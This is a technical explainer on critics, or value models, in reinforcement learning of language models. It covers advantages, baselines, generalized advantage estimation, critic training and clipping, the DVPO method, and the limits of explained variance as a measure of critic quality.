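# Value Models and Critics in Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

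## Values, advantages and baselines in language model training

A critic, or value model, is a neural network that reads a prompt and a partial answer and predicts the average reward the answer will earn if the current language model writes the rest. Developers use critics in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model writes answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The critic's predictions help determine which parts of an answer should become more likely, and by how much.

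The scores come from either a reward model or a program that checks answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the reward model, a separate network, learns to predict their preferences and then scores new answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the program returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for the sum of all primes below 20, where the checker extracts the final answer and compares it with 77. For code, the checker can run unit tests.

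Critics were a standard part of RLHF, but much of the field has since moved to critic-free methods such as GRPO, which score each answer against other answers to the same prompt. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) attributes the move to the engineering burden of a second model and to the good results of critic-free methods when critics fitted poorly. Understanding what was lost by dropping critics, and what may be worth recovering, requires a few definitions from reinforcement learning.

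### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples one. Reinforcement learning treats this as a Markov decision process, a chain of states and actions:

- The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all tokens so far.
- The action $a_t$ is the next token.
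- The transition appends that token to the text, which gives $s_{t+1}$.
- The reward $r_t$ is zero at every token except the last, where the whole response receives its score $R$.

The language model itself is the policy, written $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$: the rule that gives each possible next token its probability.

The transition is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy's sampling. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) point out in *VinePPO* that this makes it possible to return to an intermediate state by feeding the partial text back into the model, which few other reinforcement learning environments allow.

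The return from a point onward is the total reward still to come. If the only reward is $R$ at the end, the return from every position is $R$. Classical reinforcement learning often multiplies later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, but language model training usually sets $\gamma = 1$. The score applies to the whole response, and Lambert sees no principled reason to give earlier tokens less weight.

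### Value and advantage

Three quantities describe how well a response is going. The value of a state is the expected return when the current policy continues from it, and the action value is the same expectation after one particular next token:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t], \qquad Q(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, a_t].$$

The advantage, $A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$, measures how much better a token is than the policy's average choice from the same point.

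If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $V(s_t)$ is the probability that the current policy will answer correctly from state $s_t$. Appending a token leads to exactly one next state, so $Q(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1})$ for every token before the last, and the advantage is the change in the probability of success caused by the token.

Suppose that at some point the policy writes token X with probability 0.75 and token Y with probability 0.25, and that it succeeds 80% of the time after X and 40% of the time after Y. The value before the choice is $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.7$, so the advantage of X is 0.1 and the advantage of Y is −0.3. The average of these advantages, weighted by the policy's own probabilities, is zero, as it is for any policy.

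The value of a partial text depends on the policy that will continue it. The same half-finished solution has a higher value under a stronger model, and a solution with a mistake in it can still have a high value if the model usually catches the mistake. The value can be read as a probability of success only if the reward is always 0 or 1. RLHF usually subtracts a small penalty at each token for drifting from the starting model (a KL penalty), so the critic predicts the score minus the penalties still to come. Many RLVR runs omit this penalty. *TPPO* (2026) also omits it, and uses a reward of 0 or 1 at the last token with no discount.

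### The policy gradient and why a baseline is harmless

Training should raise the average reward. The gradient of that average with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$ turns out to have a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled token more likely, and $\Psi_t$ is its weight. The simplest weight is the return $R$. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy, because every token in a correct answer gets the same weight, whether it was useful or a mistake.

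Subtracting a baseline $b(s_t)$ from the return reduces the noise. It leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the token chosen at $s_t$. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, give the proof step in one line:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

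The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. Weighting every token's log-probability gradient by the same baseline $b(s)$ therefore adds zero to the expected policy gradient.

A baseline can make the gradient estimate much more precise. If a policy solves a problem nine times in ten, then without a baseline each success has weight 1 and each failure has weight 0. With a baseline of 0.9, successes have weight 0.1 and failures have weight −0.9. The average squared weight falls from 0.9 to 0.09, while the expected update stays the same. The natural baseline is the value $V(s_t)$, which turns the weight into an estimate of the advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that using the exact advantage as the weight gives almost the lowest possible variance.

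According to Venkatraman and colleagues, a baseline can use extra information without biasing the policy gradient if that information is independent of the current token, given the text before it. A reference solution meets this condition, as do other responses to the same prompt and their rewards. The current response's later tokens and final score do not, because the current token may have influenced them.

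### Generalized advantage estimation

Nobody knows the true $V$, so a critic supplies an approximation $\hat V$, which it learns by regression on observed returns. There are then two obvious ways to estimate an advantage. One is to wait for the outcome and compute $R - \hat V(s_t)$. The other is to look only one token ahead and compute the change in the critic's prediction, known as the temporal-difference residual:

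$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t),$$

where the value after the last token is zero. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, blends the two through a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ it reads

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

When $\lambda = 0$, the sum contains only the one-step change. When $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel in pairs and the sum equals $R - \hat V(s_t)$.

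For example, a four-token response gives the correct answer, so its final reward is 1. The critic's values just before each token are 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8.

| Token | Critic value before it | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

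The critic's estimate drops from 0.6 to 0.3 after the second token, so at $\lambda = 0$ training makes that token less likely. At $\lambda = 1$ training makes it more likely, because the final answer was correct. If the answer had been wrong, only the last advantage at $\lambda = 0$ would have changed, to −0.8, since the first three depend only on the critic's estimates.

Whether that is good depends on the critic. Write $e_t$ for the critic's error at position $t$, its prediction minus the true value. Putting this into the GAE sum gives the average estimate for a token:

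$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A_t \mid s_t, a_t] = A(s_t, a_t) - e_t + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}\big[e_{t+1} + \lambda e_{t+2} + \lambda^2 e_{t+3} + \dots \mid s_t, a_t\big].$$

The term $-e_t$ depends only on the text before the token, so it acts as a baseline and adds no bias. Errors at later positions can add bias, because the token affects which later states the response reaches. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proves a proposition about this bias using the fact that each later token's exact advantage averages to zero given its prefix, which leaves only the critic's errors.

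At $\lambda = 1$ the factor $(1-\lambda)$ removes those later errors, so a bad critic adds noise but no bias. When $\lambda$ is below 1, an inaccurate critic also adds bias. In the earlier example with tokens X and Y, suppose the critic wrongly puts the value after Y at 0.9 instead of 0.4 but is otherwise right. At $\lambda = 0$, Y then has an estimated advantage of 0.2 and X still has 0.1, so training favours the worse token, and more samples do not correct this. At $\lambda = 1$, the average outcome after Y remains 0.4 below the average outcome after X, whatever the critic predicts. Schulman and colleagues considered bias more harmful than noise because an algorithm with a biased gradient can settle on a poor solution even with unlimited data.

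The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on response length. Over four tokens, $\lambda = 0.95$ gives nearly the same advantage estimates as $\lambda = 1$. Over 100 tokens, the weight on the final residual falls to $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, so the early tokens of a long answer get almost all their credit from the critic. Venkatraman and colleagues advise against low $\lambda$ in language model training and use 1 in their own experiments.

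PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the algorithm that usually uses these advantages. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) to take several gradient steps on one batch of samples. It multiplies each action's advantage by the ratio of the action's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. Once that ratio has moved more than a set margin from 1 (they suggest 0.2) in the direction the advantage favours, the action's term in the objective becomes constant and no longer contributes to the gradient.

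### Critics, reward models and process reward models

Reward models and critics are easy to confuse because both read text and output a score. A reward model scores finished answers, and it is trained on human comparisons before reinforcement learning begins, then stays fixed while the policy changes. A critic estimates the expected reward from an unfinished answer. That expectation changes with the policy, so the critic has to keep training throughout. In RLVR, the checker replaces the reward model, and the critic's role stays the same.

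A process reward model scores the individual steps of a written solution, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. Lambert stresses that these labels describe the step itself and need not reflect whether the model is on the right path. In the prime-sum problem, a process reward model should label a first step that correctly lists the eight primes below 20 as correct, regardless of its author. But the value after that step might be 0.95 for a model that adds reliably and 0.5 for one that does not.

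A critic is most similar to an outcome reward model, which predicts at every token whether the final answer will be correct. When the reward is 0 or 1, the two have nearly the same target. However, an outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled answers, while a critic learns from fresh responses generated by the policy being trained.

### The credit assignment problem

A response may contain thousands of tokens and receive a single reward, but the training update must assign a weight to every token. Deciding which tokens deserve credit or blame is the credit assignment problem. For agents that use tools, this problem has two parts. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) separates how much of the final outcome to attribute to each action from how to distribute that share over the action's tokens.

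Critics are the textbook way to assign credit to individual steps, and the potential gain seems real. Kazemnejad and colleagues used sampling to estimate a model's probability of success after each step of its solutions to competition mathematics problems. Most steps barely changed this probability. In one solution they show, a single step was decisive, and after it the model always finished correctly. A perfect critic would identify that step, whereas GRPO and its relatives, in their basic form, give every token in the response the same advantage.

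The critics that PPO learned in the same study were poor at this, and barely beat chance when ranking alternative steps. More than a year later, *TPPO* still starts from the observation that PPO critics struggle to follow how value changes along a response. Shen and colleagues also estimate that using a critic roughly doubles memory and compute, since it has to be about as large as the policy. Averaging over a few sampled answers adds almost nothing to either, so a learned critic is worth using only if it predicts success accurately enough, token by token, to justify the extra resources. Whether it does depends a good deal on how developers build the critic and what they train it to predict.

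## How a token-level critic is built and trained

Most critics begin as a copy of a language model, often the same model that reinforcement learning is about to train. The model reads text through a stack of layers and produces a hidden state for every position, which is a vector of up to several thousand numbers. Its last layer, the language modelling head, converts that vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. To make a critic, developers remove this head and attach a value head, which converts the same vector into a single number:

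$$\hat V(s_t) = w^\top h_t.$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at the last token of $s_t$, and $w$ is a learned vector of the same length. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) built a critic this way for a 122-billion-parameter agent that works in a Linux terminal. The model's original head produced 248,320 scores at every position, one for each vocabulary entry, and the value head produces one.

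Each hidden state depends only on the text up to its own position, so a single pass over a finished response gives a value for every prefix. Reward models usually have the same kind of head, but according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a reward model applies it to the last token, while a critic applies it to every token.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many RLHF systems attach the value head to the policy itself instead of a separate copy. This saves most of the memory that a second network would need, but the value loss then also changes the layers the policy uses to generate text. In either design, the new head needs small starting weights, because large random ones produce erratic value estimates and unstable updates. *S3AC* (2026) reports that the head's gradients can dominate early training even with small starting weights.

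### The loss and its ideal solution

The critic learns by ordinary regression on observed returns. Kazemnejad and colleagues write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters, $T$ for the number of tokens in the response and $G_t$ for the return from token $t$ onward.

To find the ideal solution, fix one state $s_t$ and ask which prediction $v$ has the lowest expected squared error over all the ways the policy might continue. The error splits into two parts:

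$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v - G_t)^2 \mid s_t\big] = \big(v - \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(G_t \mid s_t).$$

Only the first part depends on $v$, and it is zero when $v$ equals the expected return from $s_t$, which is the value $V(s_t)$ under the policy that generated the responses. The critic can learn this value from single noisy outcomes, without direct measurements of it, because the mean outcome minimizes the expected squared error.

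Even a perfect critic has a nonzero expected loss when outcomes are random. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. If the policy succeeds from some state 70% of the time, the best prediction is 0.7, and its expected squared error is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. A value loss that has stopped falling can therefore mean that the critic is accurate or that it has stopped learning while still inaccurate.

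The way the loss is averaged over tokens also affects which prediction minimises it. *TPPO* averages over all tokens in the batch, which gives each one equal weight, so the loss is lowest at the true value. The formula above averages within each response first, which gives tokens in short responses more weight. Suppose that half the continuations from some prefix are correct and end at 500 tokens, while the other half are wrong and end at 1,000. The true value is 0.5, but the loss is lowest at a prediction of two thirds because tokens in the correct responses have twice the weight.

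### What the labels contain

When the only reward comes at the end, a correct response of 3,000 tokens gives the critic 3,000 training examples, all labeled 1, even if the policy was close to failing halfway through. *TPPO* points out that the expected label at each prefix is still the true value there, so prefixes with the same label can have different values.

A single response contains no information about where its value rose or fell, so the critic can learn this only by comparing responses. Suppose two responses to the same prompt share their first 200 tokens, then diverge, one reaching a right answer and the other a wrong one. Over the shared tokens, the text is identical but the labels are 1 and 0, so the best prediction is 0.5. After the split, the text differs too, so the critic can learn to predict a higher value for the response that reaches the right answer.

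Real training data rarely contains such clean pairs. Kazemnejad and colleagues sample eight responses per prompt, but these usually diverge early, and Yang and colleagues sample only one response per task. The critic therefore has to generalise from similar situations in other responses, such as other solutions that made the same kind of algebra mistake. Its training labels are also not independent. A batch in *T1* has 512 trajectories with roughly 10,000 trainable tokens each, so about five million labels come from only 512 outcomes.

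Yang and colleagues made the reward for each outcome more informative. In their first campaign, which gave a reward of 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, the trained model never beat the supervised model it started from. They then rewarded the number of automated checks the agent's work passed, divided by 20, so that partly solved tasks earned partial credit. This gives the critic graded targets, but the targets do not show when in the trajectory the agent earned the credit, because the whole reward still arrives at the last token.

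How well the critic generalises matters directly for training the policy. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage of token $t$ is $R - \hat V(s_t)$, so the difference between two neighbouring advantages is

$$\hat A_t - \hat A_{t+1} = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

The reward cancels in the difference between the advantages of two tokens in the same response, so only the critic's predictions can give one token more credit than another. A critic that outputs the same number at every position gives every token the same advantage, as a group baseline does.

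Not every critic uses the raw outcome as its label. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) describes critics that regress on TD($\lambda$) targets, which add the GAE advantage to the critic's earlier prediction. For the four-token response in the previous section, with critic values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 and a final reward of 1, the targets are:

| Token | Target at λ = 0 | Target at λ = 0.95 | Target at λ = 1 |
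|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

At $\lambda = 0$, each target is the critic's own prediction one token later, except at the end. The targets now differ between positions, but the differences come from the critic's earlier predictions and add no new evidence about the response. If those predictions are wrong, the critic trains on its own mistakes until information from the final rewards has propagated back through the sequence.

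### Value clipping and the training cycle

PPO limits how far the policy moves on one batch, and many implementations limit the critic in a similar way. Let $V_{\text{old}}$ be the critic's prediction before the current update. The clipped loss at each token is

$$\max\Big(\big(\hat V_\phi - G_t\big)^2,\ \big(V_{\text{clip}} - G_t\big)^2\Big), \qquad V_{\text{clip}} = V_{\text{old}} + \mathrm{clip}\big(\hat V_\phi - V_{\text{old}},\, -\epsilon_v,\, \epsilon_v\big).$$

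Suppose the old prediction is 0.5, the target is 1 and the margin $\epsilon_v$ is 0.2. Once the new prediction passes 0.7, the clipped error stays at $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and is larger than the unclipped error. The loss for this token is then constant, so the token contributes no gradient. If the prediction instead falls to 0.2, the unclipped error is larger and its gradient pushes the prediction back up. Clipping therefore removes the gradient only when the prediction has moved towards the target by more than the margin.

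The effect of a given margin depends on the reward scale. Yang and colleagues use 0.2, which equals four passed checks on their scale. The PPO critic in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses a margin of 0.5.

Clipping may not help. *Back to Basics* (2024) turned off policy and critic clipping together in RLHF and found no meaningful effect on learning. The policy loss hit its clipping limit less than 5% of the time, which suggests that the policy changed slowly anyway. The comparison didn't cover long reasoning or agent tasks, and the 2025 and 2026 critics described here still used clipping.

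One iteration of training then runs as follows:

1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the reward model or checker scores them.
2. The critic predicts a value at every token. These predictions become $V_{\text{old}}$.
3. GAE combines the rewards and $V_{\text{old}}$ into advantages and regression targets.
4. The critic takes gradient steps on the value loss.
5. The policy takes gradient steps weighted by the advantages from step 3.

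The advantages must be computed with the critic as it was before step 4. Step 4 trains the critic on each response's own outcome, so its prediction at a given token would then depend on later tokens and the reward, which breaks the condition for an unbiased baseline.

Kazemnejad and colleagues collect 512 responses per iteration and go through them twice in mini-batches of 64, which gives the critic 16 gradient steps. The critic must then adapt to the changed policy. In *T1*, it always lags slightly because the system generates each batch while the previous update is still running, so the labels reflect a policy one update old.

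### Critics in RLHF

RLHF lets developers start the critic as a copy of the reward model instead of the policy, and it adds a second kind of reward. The reward model starts as a copy of the supervised model, which developers have fine-tuned on example answers. It learns to give the answer people preferred in each pair the higher score by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

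Early open recipes initialised the critic as a copy of the reward model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) did this and also trained the critic for a while before the first policy update. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used the same initialisation in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which reproduced OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. They cite earlier evidence that this initialisation improves the first policy gradients and reduces drift from the supervised model.

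A critic can be initialized from a reward model, but the reward model's loss applies only at the token that ends the text, so training doesn't constrain its output at any other token. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues print the outputs for one summary. They begin at −4.87, −4.47, −5.85, −4.99 and −7.04, rise towards the end and reach 0.65 at the final token, which is the real score. In general, outputs before the last token were almost always negative.

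These numbers are badly wrong as predictions of the return. A critic that starts from them predicts about −5 early in a summary that will score 0.65. Its hidden states already separate good summaries from bad ones, but training has to teach the head to use them before the summary is complete. The initial error does limited harm. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rescale the advantages in each batch to have mean zero, which removes any offset that all tokens share. Their value clipping allows a change of 0.2 per batch, so closing the gap would take about 28 of the run's roughly 1,950 batches if every prediction stayed within its limit.

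The second kind of reward is the per-token KL penalty. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the supervised model, the return from token $t$ is

$$G_t = r(x, y) - \beta \sum_{k=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a 50-token summary scores 4.5 and each token costs 0.02. The return is then 3.5 from the first token, 4.0 from the twenty-sixth and 4.48 from the last. Unlike in RLVR, the labels change along the response, but only by the penalties already paid. The score itself is still a single number that every token shares.

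The penalties can be large enough to affect what the critic learns. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. In two of their runs with a one-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 per summary, which corresponds to penalties of about 2.5 and 4.25. In such a run, much of the critic's prediction reflects how far the policy will drift rather than how good the summary will be.

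Later recipes simplify both parts. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the KL penalty in the policy's loss, as they note more recent implementations do, and their critic predicts only whether the answer will be right. When the penalty is part of the reward, it passes through the advantages, so an early token can lose credit for leading to text that later drifts from the reference model, whereas a penalty in the loss acts on each token's own probabilities.

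RLVR has no reward model whose weights the critic can copy, so critics start from the weights of the policy or the supervised model. Yang and colleagues also trained their critic for one epoch on a separate pool of 14,601 tasks before using it to update the policy.

### Memory and compute

Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that the value network for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 GB of memory, including its optimizer. That is 16 bytes per parameter, enough for four 32-bit numbers: the weight, its gradient and the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps. A frozen network such as the reward model needs only its weights, often at lower precision.

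*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a training pass over the batch takes about as much as three forward passes. The critic's initial predictions take one more forward pass. GRPO avoids all of this work, but it still has to generate responses one token at a time, and that sequential step limits the speed of both methods.

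At large scale, adding a critic can determine whether a run fits on the hardware. Yang and colleagues had no extra devices for their critic, so the policy and critic, with 122 billion parameters each, took turns on the same devices, and each had to fit on them by itself. Their first joint update ran out of memory during the critic's forward pass. Most of the parameters are in expert layers, and each token uses only a few of them. The optimizer state for these layers takes 12 bytes per parameter, or about 1.4 terabytes per network, and rearranging it across devices does not reduce the total.

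Adding a critic can increase the memory and time needed for a complete training step by well under a factor of two. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. PPO used 79 GB per GPU and 70 seconds per step, compared with 64 GB and 58 seconds for GRPO with five responses per prompt. With a 3-billion-parameter model, PPO needed 47% more memory than GRPO but took almost the same time.

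### Training the critic once, before the policy

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (ICLR 2026) argues that RLHF does not need to train a critic alongside the policy. The reward model learns from a dataset of human preferences, and the critic learns from the reward model. Policy training brings in no new human judgements, so Huang, Wang and colleagues conclude that learning a critic online adds no information. They propose training a value model directly on the preference data and then freezing it, and call this method Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO).

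Their value model estimates the action value $Q(s_t, a_t)$, the expected return after choosing a given next token. The training data consists of prompts, answers from several models, and a score for each answer. When only preferences are available, the preferred answer gets a score of 1 and the other gets −1, which worked about as well as using scores. At each token before the last, the model learns to match its own estimate at the next token. At the last token, it learns to match the answer's score. The model also takes samples of the policy's answers to unrelated questions as input, so that one network can in principle adjust its estimates to different policies.

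The frozen model then replaces both the reward model and the critic in PPO. The policy update uses its estimate of $Q$ directly as the advantage, without subtracting the usual baseline. In the earlier example, where the policy succeeds 80% of the time after token X and 40% of the time after token Y, the weights on X and Y would be 0.8 and 0.4 instead of 0.1 and −0.3. The average gradient is the same, but individual estimates of it are noisier.

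Huang, Wang and colleagues compared DVPO with PPO on three benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. MT-Bench gives a score out of 10, and the other two give a win rate in percent against a reference model.

| Starting model | MT-Bench, PPO | MT-Bench, DVPO | Arena-Hard, PPO | Arena-Hard, DVPO | AlpacaEval 2, PPO | AlpacaEval 2, DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 5.33 | 5.73 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 11.54 | 12.33 |
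| Llama 3 8B, base | 4.98 | 5.01 | 11.7 | 11.8 | 11.14 | 11.33 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 6.55 | 6.79 | 19.4 | 24.7 | 19.62 | 27.43 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 7.55 | 7.72 | 36.3 | 39.2 | 34.98 | 42.59 |

DVPO is ahead in every column, though the gaps are tiny on the 8B base model. Its largest gain on Mistral is partly due to a weak PPO run, since GRPO reached 27.19 on the same benchmark. The savings in memory and time are clearer. DVPO used 23% less memory than PPO on the 8B base model and 34% less on the 3B one, and its steps were 32% and 43% shorter. Its memory use was close to that of GRPO, which has no critic, so a frozen critic adds little memory.

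The theoretical argument is weaker than the results. Its central lemma assumes that the pretrained value model and the values derived from the reward model are both close to the true action values of the current policy. They are therefore close to each other and produce similar policy gradients. The lemma does not address the hard part, which is whether a frozen model stays close as the policy changes. An online critic gets no new information about human preferences, but it is trained on the current policy's continuations, which the value depends on.

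Huang, Wang and colleagues also measured how often each kind of critic gave the better of two answers the higher value. With Llama 3 8B, the pretrained model did so 68.1% of the time and the PPO critic 60.6%. On prompts from a different dataset, the figures were 63.3% and 57.5%. This test favours the pretrained model, because ranking answers from many different models is close to what it trained on. A PPO critic trains only on its own policy's answers, to predict how they will turn out.

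They limit their claim to training without new reward signals and warn that a frozen critic may fail when the policy changes greatly. The first condition excludes RLVR, because the checker provides new information with every answer it marks. In *T1*, for example, each reward comes from tests run on what the agent has just done, and a dataset collected in advance doesn't contain those results.

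## What explained variance shows about a critic

Because even a perfect critic has a nonzero training loss, developers usually judge a critic by its explained variance, which compares the variance of its errors with the variance of the returns:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(R - \hat V(s_t)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

Explained variance is 1 for a critic that predicts every return exactly and 0 for one that outputs the same number everywhere. It is negative when the critic's errors vary more than the returns do. In *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li et al., 2026), the explained variance of a critic trained on mathematics problems rose from −32 at initialization to about 0.55 after 800 steps.

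At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is $R - \hat V(s_t)$, so explained variance is the share of the advantages' variance that the critic removes compared with a constant baseline, as Venkatraman and colleagues point out. If half of all answers are correct, the returns have a variance of 0.25, and a critic with an explained variance of 0.8 leaves advantages with a variance of 0.05. At lower $\lambda$, the advantages also contain the critic's later predictions, so explained variance no longer measures how much of their variance the critic removes.

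A constant error does not affect explained variance, so a critic that predicts 0.3 too high at every token scores the same as an otherwise identical critic without that error.

Kazemnejad and colleagues used explained variance to check whether their PPO runs did worse than runs with Monte Carlo value estimates because the critics were undertrained. The critics' explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks, and the researchers took this as a sign that the critics were well trained. Yet the same critics ranked alternative steps at close to chance. Both results are possible because a critic can reach high explained variance by using the prompt alone.

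### A critic that scores 0.81 without reading the response

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the policy solves half the prompts 5% of the time and the other half 95% of the time. A critic outputs 0.05 at every token of a response to a hard prompt and 0.95 at every token of a response to an easy one. Half of all answers are correct, so the returns have a variance of 0.25. The critic's errors have only the variance among responses to the same prompt, which is $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$. Its explained variance is therefore $1 - 0.0475/0.25 = 0.81$.

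This critic has learned which prompts are hard and nothing about the responses, so it assigns credit no more finely than a group baseline.

The law of total variance shows where the score comes from. Write $x$ for the prompt and $V(x)$ for the policy's expected return before it writes anything. At a given position $t$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(V(x)\big)}_{\text{prompt difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(V(s_t) \mid x)\big]}_{\text{progress within responses}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid s_t)\big]}_{\text{remaining chance}}.$$

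*EasyPPO* (2026) uses the same law to split the return variance of a single prompt across the prefixes that the policy might write. Only the progress part is useful for assigning credit to tokens, since it measures how much the chance of success differs between partial responses to the same prompt. The remaining variance comes from tokens that the policy has yet to write, so no critic that reads only the text so far can predict it. This limits the explained variance that any critic can reach. If the policy solved every prompt half the time, even a perfect critic would have an explained variance of 0 at the first token.

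In the illustration, prompt difficulty accounts for 0.2025 of the total variance of 0.25, so a critic that predicts only prompt difficulty scores 0.81. A critic that also read the responses and removed half of the remaining variance would score 0.905, which is less than 0.1 higher. Computing explained variance separately for each prompt makes the difference obvious, because the first critic then scores 0 and the second 0.5.

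Explained variance also depends on which prompts are in the batch. Many group-based runs discard prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong. With eight responses per prompt, this filter removes about two thirds of the groups in the illustration, and the prompts that remain have average success rates of about 15% and 85%. The critic's explained variance falls from 0.81 to 0.46, even though its predictions are unchanged.

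This effect may explain part of a gap between two runs of a 35-billion-parameter model in *S3AC*. The runs reached nearly the same benchmark average. Near the end of training, however, the critic's explained variance was 0.37 in the run with groups of eight responses, which used such a filter, and 0.67 in the run with single rollouts, which did not. The two runs also had different policies, so the filter may not account for the whole gap.

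Comparisons between training methods have the same problem. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports higher explained variance late in training for its own method than for PPO, although both critics had the same regression target. It cautions that each score is computed on that policy's own responses and depends on how much their returns vary, so the gap does not show that the critic became more accurate. Explained variance can also be high when training has gone wrong. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), one PPO variant's critic scored above 0.95 late in each run, after the policy's reward had collapsed.

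### Evidence that critics learn prompt difficulty

The value at the first position, $\hat V(s_0)$, depends only on the prompt, so it is the critic's estimate of the prompt's difficulty. *S3AC* tests this estimate by freezing the policy and critic from its 35B single-rollout run and independently sampling responses to each prompt. Prompts with higher $\hat V(s_0)$ tend to have higher average returns.

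The critic's estimate affects how much training penalizes a failure. In these runs, a wrong answer earns −1 and a correct one +1. Among failed responses longer than 20,000 tokens, the average advantage stayed near zero on hard prompts and below −1 on easy ones. Training therefore penalizes the policy little for failures the critic predicted.

Li and colleagues separate difficulty from progress more directly. They measure AUC, the probability that the critic gives a randomly chosen correct response a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. They took 1,024 responses to 128 problems, cut them off at increasing lengths, and compared the critic's value for each prefix with the final outcome of the full response. After 256 tokens the AUC was already 0.958, largely because the critic recognised hard problems. When they compared only attempts at the same problem, the AUC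 started near chance and rose to 0.84 at 4,096 tokens. The critic did learn to follow the reasoning, but it needed many more tokens to distinguish between attempts than to recognise a hard problem.

They also found that explained variance can be a useful signal. Across nine checkpoints of one critic, it had a correlation of 0.91 with the AUC for attempts at the same problem, which improved from 0.765 to 0.842. All nine checkpoints came from a single run on one set of problems, so a change in explained variance likely reflected a change in the critic. Its level is harder to compare between runs. This critic reached only about 0.55, while Kazemnejad and colleagues measured 0.7 to 0.9 for critics that could hardly rank next steps.

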